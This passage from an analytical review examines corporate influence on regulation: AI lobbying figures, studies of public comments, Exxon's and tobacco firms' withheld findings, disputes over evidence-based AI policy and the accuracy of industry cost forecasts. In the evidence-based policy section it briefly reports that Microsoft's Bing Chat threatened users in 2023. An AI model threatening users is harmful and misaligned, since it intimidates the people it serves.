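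Leach reads this as industry influence on how senators understood the technology, but the quotations don't show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image didn't speak until the third. Senators may have held these beliefs before the hearings, and they could have picked them up from the press as easily as from witnesses.

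Companies outnumber other interests more clearly in lobbying. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the disclosure forms that lobbyists file with the House of Representatives. In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI issues at least once. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. One lobbyist can serve several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Corporations or their trade groups were the client in 82% of the 6,110 pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

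These figures measure how widely AI features in lobbying, not how much work lobbyists do on it. A tax lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else. The search also covered data centres and autonomous vehicles, although 90% of the lobbyists it found had mentioned AI by name. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports a narrower count by the research group OpenSecrets, which found 774 organisations with AI lobbyists in 2025, while Public Citizen found more than 1,000.

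The corporate clients include Netflix, hospitals and electricity companies, and each may want something different from what an AI developer wants. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their data show that lobbying grew while Congress passed little, but the same pattern would appear if the prospect of legislation attracted the lobbyists.

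AI companies' own lobbying spending is still rising. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported that all three spent a record quarterly amount between July and September. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The total is less than the headline's $7.5 million, which comes from a watchdog group, and the companies use different accounting methods, so the amounts are not strictly comparable.

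Written comments cost less than a team of lobbyists, and a wider range of people send them. Businesses wrote 709 of the 2,664 longer comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, or 27%. In an Australian consultation on AI, *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that 36% of respondents were individuals, 24% were firms and 14% were nonprofits. The mix varied considerably across the three countries in that study, partly because governments publicised their consultations differently. Officials can therefore affect who supplies their evidence by how they publicise a consultation.

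### What commenters cite

To learn what evidence each type of commenter supplies, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for notices about AI. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket is the file on one proposed rule or request for information, and all 40 had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance document. They then removed comments under two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and attached supplementary documents, which left 2,664 comments.

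The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations and the sentences they supported. They gave it separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, because each format places the source in a different part of the document. They checked the output against 101 comments that they had annotated by hand. Depending on the type of citation text, 80% to 82% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of what they had annotated. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

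Long comments contain more citations than short ones, so the researchers adjusted for length when comparing commenters. Their statistical model also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The last column of the table multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations at typical length |
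|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The groups also used different kinds of sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms arguing informally and associations addressing agencies in legal terms.

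The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work most, because an earlier study of the food industry's submissions on public health had found that pattern. Instead, self-citation was common among all kinds of commenters. Of the 779 commenters, 56% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

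When businesses cited their own research, about 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 49% for civil society organisations and 39% for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study. A preprint isn't necessarily weak evidence in a field that publishes this way, and 42% of all research citations in the corpus were to preprints. Businesses' own work made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities, although the paper's discussion says that businesses refer most often to their own research.

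Tran and colleagues compare these results with the claim that industry uses comments for information capture, Wendy Wagner's term for gaining control of a decision through the volume and complexity of the information supplied. If AI companies were doing this, their comments would probably contain more technical literature than other people's, but they contain less. The researchers conclude that comments alone offer little support for the claim. They think the risk may come from a small set of organisations of various types that repeatedly submit their own evidence.

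This is weaker evidence against information capture than it first appears. One way to overwhelm an agency is to submit very long comments, and comparing comments at equal length hides this. Leaving out attachments could hide even more of the volume. A firm's most useful evidence, such as an internal test result or an estimate of compliance costs, may also have no publication to cite. Tran and colleagues note that companies also have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

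The finding still affects how far officials can trust what they read. They can look up a citation, but they have little reason to believe an unsupported assertion from a firm with a stake in the answer. Tran and colleagues also point out that citing so little is inconsistent with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

The researchers are less convincing when they assign roles. They borrow the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an issue advocate, who uses evidence to narrow the choices, and an honest broker, who uses it to widen them. They class businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers because the civil society organisations cite more of every kind of source. But an advocacy group can cite thirty varied sources in favour of a single policy. The researchers did not record which options a comment endorsed, why it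 cited a source, or what officials did with it.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to identify the main topics in letters about the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI, and in the finished plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other groups focused more on developing it. The plan's topics resembled those of the private sector, especially on security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns were less prominent.

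### Whether comments change rules

Early studies of notice and comment found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, challenged that finding. It covered almost 1,700 comments and more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001, and examined whether rules moved toward the more or less regulation that commenters wanted between the proposal and the final version. Only business comments had a measurable influence on final rules, and that influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

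Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, gives a different impression. When an agency finishes a rule, it publishes an explanation that cites and answers comments. Love found that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues' description of the study, agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that replying to an objection helps an agency defend the rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted.

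Both results could be true of the same rule. Suppose an industry raises 20 objections and the agency answers all of them, rejects 19 and accepts the one that would have cost the most. Love's count would show that 95% of the citations led to nothing, while the Yackees' comparison may well show that the rule moved the industry's way. Love's measure can also miss supporters' success, because a commenter who asks the agency to keep a requirement gets what it wants when the text stays the same. Love's study does show that an agency's mention of a comment is poor evidence that the comment had any effect.

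*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) looked at individual obligations, such as a deadline, an emissions limit or a duty to report. Fan and Yao chose 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), favouring ones that had attracted a lot of attention. These had 70,075 comments in total. A language model extracted 12,243 obligations from the proposed rules and identified which comments addressed each one. A separate program compared the wording of the proposed and final rules. Fan and Yao counted an obligation as revised if the EPA had edited it, changed its substance or dropped it.

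The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Much of that gap may reflect differences between rules rather than responsiveness to comments, because a controversial rule can attract many comments and also change a lot for other reasons. Within a single rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times higher for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are consistent with a modest effect or none.

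Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The agency revised 62% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that chance could explain. If the agency had treated comments like votes, it should have revised opposed obligations more often. The comparison is rough because an obligation with both an opponent and a supporter counts in both groups.

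Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, or 5.6%, while the agency revised about 6,300. Even if it had revised all 684, nearly nine in ten revisions would have concerned obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Fan and Yao suggest that most changes have other causes, such as review by the White House budget office, second thoughts among the agency's technical staff, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation.

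These figures probably understate the influence of industry comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, the format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao's sample includes the text of just 1,634 attachments. It therefore probably contains few detailed letters from companies. The method would also tend to miss a comment that criticised a rule's whole approach without discussing a particular clause, even if the agency rewrote many clauses in response.

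Fan and Yao also tried to separate organisations from individuals. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations were most of the commenters on 87% of those that received only editorial changes and on 57% of those whose substance changed. This would be surprising if organisations usually got the substantive changes they wanted. But the editorial group had only 15 obligations, and Fan and Yao had to guess each commenter's type from the submission's title. With a stricter method of guessing, organisations were the majority on only four of 111 obligations, too few for a useful comparison.

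They conclude more broadly that the inequality arises before the agency responds. Anyone may comment, but to write a useful comment, a person has to find the clause that matters, work out its consequences and propose an alternative before the deadline. Tran and colleagues cite a supporting survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A company with a compliance department can supply these far more easily than someone who lives near one of its plants.

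All three studies of influence cover what happens after an agency publishes its proposal. A firm that had already persuaded officials in private meetings would have no reason to ask for changes, so a comparison of the proposed and final texts would show no influence.

### Why agreement does not prove capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest, and that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. A match between a rule and a firm's wishes doesn't meet that standard, because the match could have several other causes. Carpenter developed the standard further in a chapter on detecting and measuring capture.

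The government may have wanted the same thing as the companies from the start, which could explain any overlap Karakanta and colleagues found between the AI Action Plan and the letters. President Trump's order commissioning the plan, signed before the consultation opened, had already set the goal of sustaining American dominance in AI. An administration with that goal might have written much the same plan without hearing from any company. Companies that had read the order also had good reason to frame their letters in its terms, so the government may have influenced the letters.

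Some agreement will also occur by chance. About half of the less-discussed obligations in Fan and Yao's sample changed between proposal and final rule. A company that asked for changes to 20 clauses and saw ten of them change would have done no better than that average. The company could still claim credit for those changes, and its critics could cite them as proof of regulatory capture.

Even when a comment clearly changed a rule, the public may have gained. Suppose an agency gives manufacturers six months to run a safety test, and a firm wins an extension by pointing out the two-year queue at the only laboratory. The extension saves the firm money, but it probably serves the public too if the original deadline would have forced safe products off the market. To call it capture, a critic would have to show that the extra accidents during the delay did more harm than the shortages would have,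 and that the firm set out to get a longer delay than the queue justified.

Evidence of that kind is hard to find in a public docket. It might include drafts of the rule from before and after a private meeting, or company emails showing that the firm knew the queue was really three months long. It would also help to know how the agency treated similar deadlines that no company had opposed. If the agency extended those too, the firm's comment probably made little difference.

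## How evidence is withheld, selected and framed

Internal company emails sometimes become public, usually because a court, a journalist or a former employee has obtained them. Some show that a firm can mislead lawmakers without telling a provable lie. It can keep its own findings private, choose which studies to cite, fund groups that look independent, or submit more material than officials can check.

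### Findings that stayed inside the company

Exxon scientists were warning the company's executives about global warming by 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) measured how accurate those warnings were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five papers from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the 16 came from models company scientists had built or run themselves, mostly with academic collaborators.

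The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019. They counted it as accurate if the gap between the projected and observed trends fell within the statistical margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) met this test, and 12 did once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels. Some graphs showed several emissions scenarios. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83%) met the test without this adjustment.

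The company's projections were about as good as 18 that academic and government scientists published between 1970 and 2007.

| | ExxonMobil | Academic and government |
|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20°C ± 0.04 | 0.19°C ± 0.03 |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

A skill score of 100% means a perfect match with observed temperatures. Zero means that the projection did no better than assuming no change.

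Exxon's public statements differed from its own projections. A 1988 internal memo described the company's strategy, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the science was not good enough for "reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models could not really show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

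The margins of error that Exxon's scientists gave their managers are better evidence of what the company believed than the accuracy of a forecast, which doesn't prove that anyone there knew in 1982 that it would come true. The margins averaged about 21% either way, close to the 16% that independent researchers gave, and they excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but readers can check the documents for themselves.

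"Withholding" describes only part of this case. Exxon's scientists published some of their projections, and Congress had other sources, including the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, who presented his own projections to legislators in 1988. In its public statements, Exxon concealed that its experts agreed with outside scientists. Sceptical legislators would have found that admission hard to dismiss coming from an oil company. Most of the statements that Supran and colleagues quote come from press releases, interviews and company publications, so they show how the company spoke to the public more than how it testified.

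On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each replied that he believed it was not. One of the companies was Brown & Williamson. Its general counsel in 1963, Addison Yeaman, had written in a memo that year that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug".

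Two weeks later, the subcommittee heard from Victor DeNoble, who had worked for Philip Morris in the early 1980s. He had found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper on the experiments and then closed his laboratory.

The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges. Each had testified about his own belief, and a lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier does not establish what a different man believed in 1994. The oath therefore gave the subcommittee little protection. Legislators already had the US Surgeon General's 1988 conclusion that nicotine was addictive, but they needed the executives to tell them about DeNoble's unpublished research and that Philip Morris had stopped it.

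Legislators can infer that a silent witness is withholding unfavorable evidence only if they suspect that the witness has evidence to disclose. Few people outside Philip Morris had any reason to ask about its research on rats.

### Selected studies

Firms can also mislead with research that anyone can look up. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) examines what the makers of ultra-processed food and soft drinks told the World Health Organization (WHO) in four consultations on diet and disease between 2016 and 2018. Of the 393 responses, 33 came from the industry, all through trade associations, and 26 of those were usable.

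The researchers picked out every statement that presented something as a fact about the effects of regulation or its alternatives, such as a claim that taxes on sugary drinks don't reduce obesity. There were 114, and the evidence behind them thinned out at each step of checking:

- 71 claims referred to some evidence.
- 56 gave enough detail for the researchers to identify it. Five associations made all of these.
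- The 56 claims rested on 39 distinct sources. About two-thirds of the sources had funding from the food industry or some other link to it, and 16 had gone through external peer review.
- Six claims cited research that was both peer-reviewed and independent of the industry. In the researchers' judgment, none of the six represented its source properly.

The Italian association Federalimentare, for example, wrote that the available evidence did not support a causal link between sugar and obesity. It said that obesity had risen in Britain, Australia and Canada while sugar consumption fell. Even if those trends are right, they don't rule out such a link, because people may also have exercised less or eaten more of something else. Obesity might have risen faster if sugar consumption had not fallen.

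Selection can begin before anyone writes a submission. Lauber and colleagues cite a finding about systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Among reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain, those with a declared conflict of interest were five times more likely than independent ones to conclude that there was no positive association. A trade association could quote such a review accurately and still give officials an unrepresentative picture of the evidence.

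The low count of well-supported claims is more informative than the verdict on the last six, because six is a small number and the verdict depends on how the researchers read each source. They also counted a financial tie within about five years of publication as an industry link, but a study with such a tie can still be right. The main gap is that they did not check health charities' submissions the same way, so the results don't show whether the industry was unusually careless with evidence or whether most people who write to the WHO are careless too.

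### Support that looks independent

If a company and a charity raise the same objection to a rule, an official may reasonably count it as two opinions. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, examined whether money sometimes links such companies and charities. It matched grants from the charitable foundations of large US companies with comments that firms and non-profits sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016. The grants are legal, but an official reading a comment would find them hard to trace.

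Bertrand and colleagues found that a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from that company. They looked at timing because a company may give to groups that already care about the same subjects and would comment on the same rules without a grant. They also used software to compare the wording of comments, and found that when a company commented on a rule, its recent grantees' comments resembled its own more closely than other non-profits' comments did.

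The third result was that an agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to a company's comment when the company's recent grantees had also commented. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds because, as Alexander Love found, agencies often discuss comments without changing the rule.

The timing also doesn't show whether a grant persuaded a charity to take up the donor's cause or paid for a comment that the charity already wanted to write but couldn't afford. In the second case the charity is sincere, but in both cases the official is wrong to treat its comment as an independent check on the company's.

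Companies can support academics in the same way. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, write that after the 2007 financial crash, the US securities industry's trade association paid professors at elite universities to comment on proposed reforms. Most of their comments opposed the reforms.

### More than anyone can read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner argued that US rulemaking rewards people for sending agencies too much information, which can be a problem even if every page is accurate. Courts are reluctant to hear objections that a company never raised with the agency, so its lawyers have good reason to raise every one they can think of. A trial judge can exclude irrelevant evidence and limit the length of briefs, but rulemaking has no comparable filter.

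Suppose companies file 24,000 pages on a proposed rule, and a careful reader can get through 40 pages a day, or 2,400 in 60 working days. An agency could assign ten people to read everything in that period, though they would have little time left for other work. A consumer group with one analyst would read a tenth of the material and could not tell whether the rest contained an error worth answering. Wagner worries that such groups drop out, leaving the agency to settle the details with the companies.

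She and two colleagues, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, later studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Industry dominated the record, with about four-fifths of the comments and nearly all of the recorded contacts with officials before the agency published its proposals. These counts don't show that the volume was excessive or that it drove public interest groups away. Those groups may have lacked the money to take part even if the files had been short.

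This also makes information capture hard to regulate. In the earlier example of a safety test that only one laboratory runs, the two-year queue might appear on page 900 of a company's submission. A page limit would reduce the padding the agency has to read, but it could also keep the queue from being mentioned.

### What researchers have documented for AI

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of these practices in the AI industry, based on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In nine interviews, experts identified "information management" as an important channel of influence, which in practice mostly meant withholding information. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Others mentioned secrecy about training data, slow answers to official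 inquiries, and companies that publicised selected examples of responsible use to make regulation look less necessary.

Experts mentioned agenda-setting more often, in 15 interviews. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue "in the … technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents, and compared arguing with them there to disputing the military's statistics with the military. The staffer also recalled a hearing at which former senior officials spoke for a cryptocurrency exchange. They gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited their employer, so discarding their evidence would have meant losing the expertise too.

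Information overload came up in only one interview, where the example was the many industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tran and colleagues found that AI companies' comments to agencies contained fewer citations than other groups' comments. So far there is more testimony about AI companies saying too little than too much.

The interview counts show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how often companies used it. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The researchers also left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so nobody in the sample could speak for a developer, which might have said that it kept details of GPT-4 or its training data secret to protect them from rivals. Most of the experts did not believe that industry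 had captured US AI policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the problem using news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles. Experts on the subject had collected 25 of these, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

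The researchers found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and interpreting them contentiously. About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers classed as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) or that it is red tape (15%).

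How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on who had picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' selection but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The definitions also left a lot to judgment. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team could easily have arrived at a different total.

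The larger limitation is that news coding can record attempts at influence but not their effects. A story in which an executive calls a bill red tape is evidence that he made the argument, but not that any legislator believed him, that the bill changed, or that the public lost by the change. He might also have been right about the bill. Birhane and colleagues say that their work does not measure how much capture occurs or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes a comment on the findings that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempted capture and citizens' loss of influence.

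Yew and Judge, who study how companies frame their technology, call a protective tool "anti-regulatory" if it also helps its owner avoid or change a law. Google, for example, told the European Commission that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that doing so would make it hard to comply with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements. The privacy benefit may be real, but using these technologies would also make it harder for regulators to inspect the data.

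Yew and Judge's main example for AI safety is the word "nascent". In 2023 OpenAI described the evaluation of AI risks and capabilities as nascent and urged governments to help it mature. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the field's nascency was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies rely on evaluations in their voluntary safety policies, and Anthropic's describes them as providing "strong evidence" about what a model can do. Yew and Judge think these two claims reinforce each other by making evaluations appear rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for outside regulation.

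Both claims can be true, because a company can rewrite its own policy next month if a test turns out to be unreliable, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a statute. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety tools fail or that companies built them to block laws. Their paper is conceptual and uses selected examples, so it doesn't estimate how common the practice is or show whether it has changed any rule. It does give legislators a reason to ask a witness who calls the science too young why the company trusts the same science when it decides to release a product.

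### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In all of these cases, somebody could tell lawmakers that the evidence was not yet strong enough to act on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for a high standard of proof could delay AI regulation as they delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. It quotes Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

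Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what caused it. Some harms are also much harder to measure in a laboratory than others, and there is no data on kinds of accidents that have never happened. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait indefinitely, since the firms best placed to provide it have little reason to.

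Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, which limits what developers can do with their systems. A process rule governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models or report serious incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to pass process rules, because they produce the missing evidence.

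Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous and would do $1 billion of harm, and that banning it would cost the public $300 million in lost benefits. A ban would prevent $200 million of harm on average, so it isn't worthwhile on current evidence. Now suppose a $10 million reporting rule would reveal the danger in time. If the product is dangerous, the government could ban it, for a net gain of $700 million. That is worth $140 million on average, 14 times the cost of the rule.

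The argument depends on the reports being cheap and informative. If they had less than a one in 14 chance of revealing the danger, the rule would cost more than it was worth. Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light because leading developers have already promised to do much of what they propose, but this reason doesn't apply to smaller companies that have made no such promises. They also address the objection that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were needed.

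Their historical comparison is less persuasive. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. The two do sound alike, but so would a statement that correctly dismissed a false alarm. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green was well placed to judge his own company's motives, but those may have little in common with the motives of a computer scientist who doubts a forecast about AI.

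Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had company ties that it did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies. Readers needed that information to judge the authors' independence. The unlisted ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong, and the other 12 authors had no such ties.

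The case against acting on thin evidence is that a badly designed rule can itself do harm. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that laws such as the EU AI Act treat safety benchmarks like crash tests for cars, although a model's score does not predict how it will behave in use. A regulator who relied on such scores could approve a dangerous system and reassure the public about it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) makes a related point with a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. This could happen, for example, if the creator spends less on safety because the law now requires the specialists to provide it. In the same model, suitable standards for both the creator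 and the specialists improve safety and performance. The result is therefore a reason to take care over whom a rule covers and how strict it is, but not a reason to delay regulation for its own sake.

The two camps have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. It is harder to decide which duties count as gathering evidence. Casper and colleagues list mandatory risk assessments by outside experts as a process rule, but a developer that had to delay a product until the assessors finished would experience the duty as a restriction.

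## How accurate forecasts of regulatory cost have been

Firms' most common objection to a proposed rule is that it will cost too much. Once a rule has been in force for a few years, researchers can test this claim, unlike most of what firms tell legislators, by comparing the forecast with what firms spent.

### Comparing a forecast with an outcome

Comparing forecast and actual costs is difficult because the result can depend on how cost is measured, and each side in a dispute could choose the measure that suits it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, give the example of an imaginary industry of 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. A regulator wants to cut each plant's emissions to 25 units and expects each plant to spend $200,000, or $20 million in total. Suppose there turn out to be 200 plants, each had been emitting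 only 50 units, and each spends $100,000. The forecast was then twice the actual cost per plant, exactly right in total, and too low per unit of pollution removed ($2,667 forecast, $4,000 actual).

The cost calculated after a rule takes effect is also an estimate, because nobody can observe what firms would have spent without the rule. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, a review of 24 regulations by the research institute Resources for the Future, calls constructing a credible alternative history the most demanding part of such studies. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, expected its 1978 limit on cotton dust to cost textile makers $280 million a year, and a later study found they had spent $83 million. Part of the gap arose because mills modernised to meet foreign competition, which made dust easier to control.

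Low spending can also mean that firms did not comply. OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to meet a 1976 standard for coke ovens. They spent $5–7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. Harrington and colleagues point out that society also gets less benefit in such cases.

Sometimes the rule changes after the forecast. The estimated cost of record-keeping under the limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, fell from $300 million to $2.4 million within a year. Regulators had moved the duty from the many businesses that used the chemicals to the few that made or imported them.

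Innovation, by contrast, actually lowers the cost of complying with a rule. By the early 1990s, most new American cars had air conditioners that ran on a CFC substitute nobody could produce commercially in 1986. But innovation takes time, and Harrington and colleagues point out that industry protests often delay a rule. A forecast that looks far too high in hindsight might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

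### Regulators' forecasts

Harrington and colleagues found 25 rules, mostly American, that had both an agency's forecast and a detailed later study. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within its stated margin of error or if the forecast was within 25% of the outcome. In the paper's table of results, forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, too low for two and accurate for five, and the other six could not be determined. The paper's summary gives six as the number that were too low, but six is the number of rules whose cost per unit of pollution removed was underestimated. In the journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for three.

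Agencies overestimated unit costs much less consistently than total costs. In the 1999 sample, the EPA's forecasts of unit costs were too high for three rules and too low for four, while OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two. The agencies overestimated total costs mainly because they expected their rules to remove more pollution, or protect more workers, than the rules did. However, agencies overestimated unit costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, probably because such rules leave firms free to find methods that forecasters haven't thought of.

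These results provide little direct evidence about industry testimony, because the researchers excluded industry's own forecasts. But agencies get much of their data from the firms they regulate, and firms also correct the agencies' mistakes selectively. A company that sees an estimate far below its likely costs will complain, and nobody has an equally strong reason to complain about one that is far too high. If an agency makes ten estimates that are too high and ten that are too low, and companies get six of the low ones corrected, ten of the remaining 14 errors will be overestimates, even though the agency began with no bias.

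### Industry's own forecasts

Fewer studies assess industry's forecasts separately. The earliest, which consultants completed for the EPA in 1980, covered capital spending under five rules from the 1970s. Industry's forecasts were too high in four cases and the EPA's in three. *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared forecasts for US vehicle and fuel rules with later price changes. Forecasts from all sources tended to be too high, but the EPA's were closest. For the fuel rules, industry's forecasts were between nearly two and six times the actual price increase, according to *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006), a report for the European Commission.

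Oosterhuis and colleagues also collected European examples. The economists Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges published a mostly American list in The American Prospect in 1997, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *Press Examine Historical Evidence on the Costs of Regulation* quotes a comparison that Politico drew from a 2005 White House report. The table gives only industry's figures.

| Rule and measure | Industry's forecast | Outcome | Comparison reported by |
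|---|---|---|---|
| US acid rain programme: permit to emit a ton of sulphur dioxide | $1,500 | About $100 in 1997 | The American Prospect |
| US acid rain programme: cost per year | $5.5 billion, rising to $7.1 billion after 2000 | $1.1–1.8 billion | Center for Progressive Reform |
| US limits on CFCs: added price of a new car | $650–1,200 | $40–400 | The American Prospect |
| CFC phase-out: price of a substitute | 10 times the price of CFCs | 3–5 times | Oosterhuis and colleagues |
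| California low-emission vehicles: added cost per car | $788 | $83 | Harrington and colleagues |
| UK power stations, sulphur controls: rise in generating cost | 25–30% | 2.5–5% | Oosterhuis and colleagues |
| German power stations, sulphur controls: cost of equipment | About twice the regulator's estimate | Up to about 1.25 times the regulator's estimate | Oosterhuis and colleagues |

All seven forecasts were too high, but several of the gaps are smaller than they look. Permit prices fell partly because the government issued more permits at the start than people had expected. Harrington and colleagues cite an economist who thought the fair comparison was between a forecast of $250 and a price of about $125. Another forecast for the same programme was accurate. In 1990 the consultancy ICF predicted that the first phase would cost $450–860 million a year, and two later studies put the cost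 in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million.

The $83 outcome in California comes from a survey by the state regulator, which had an interest in defending its own forecast of $114. Analysts on the two sides also disagreed about whether to count indirect costs, so the $788 estimate may include costs that the $83 figure leaves out.

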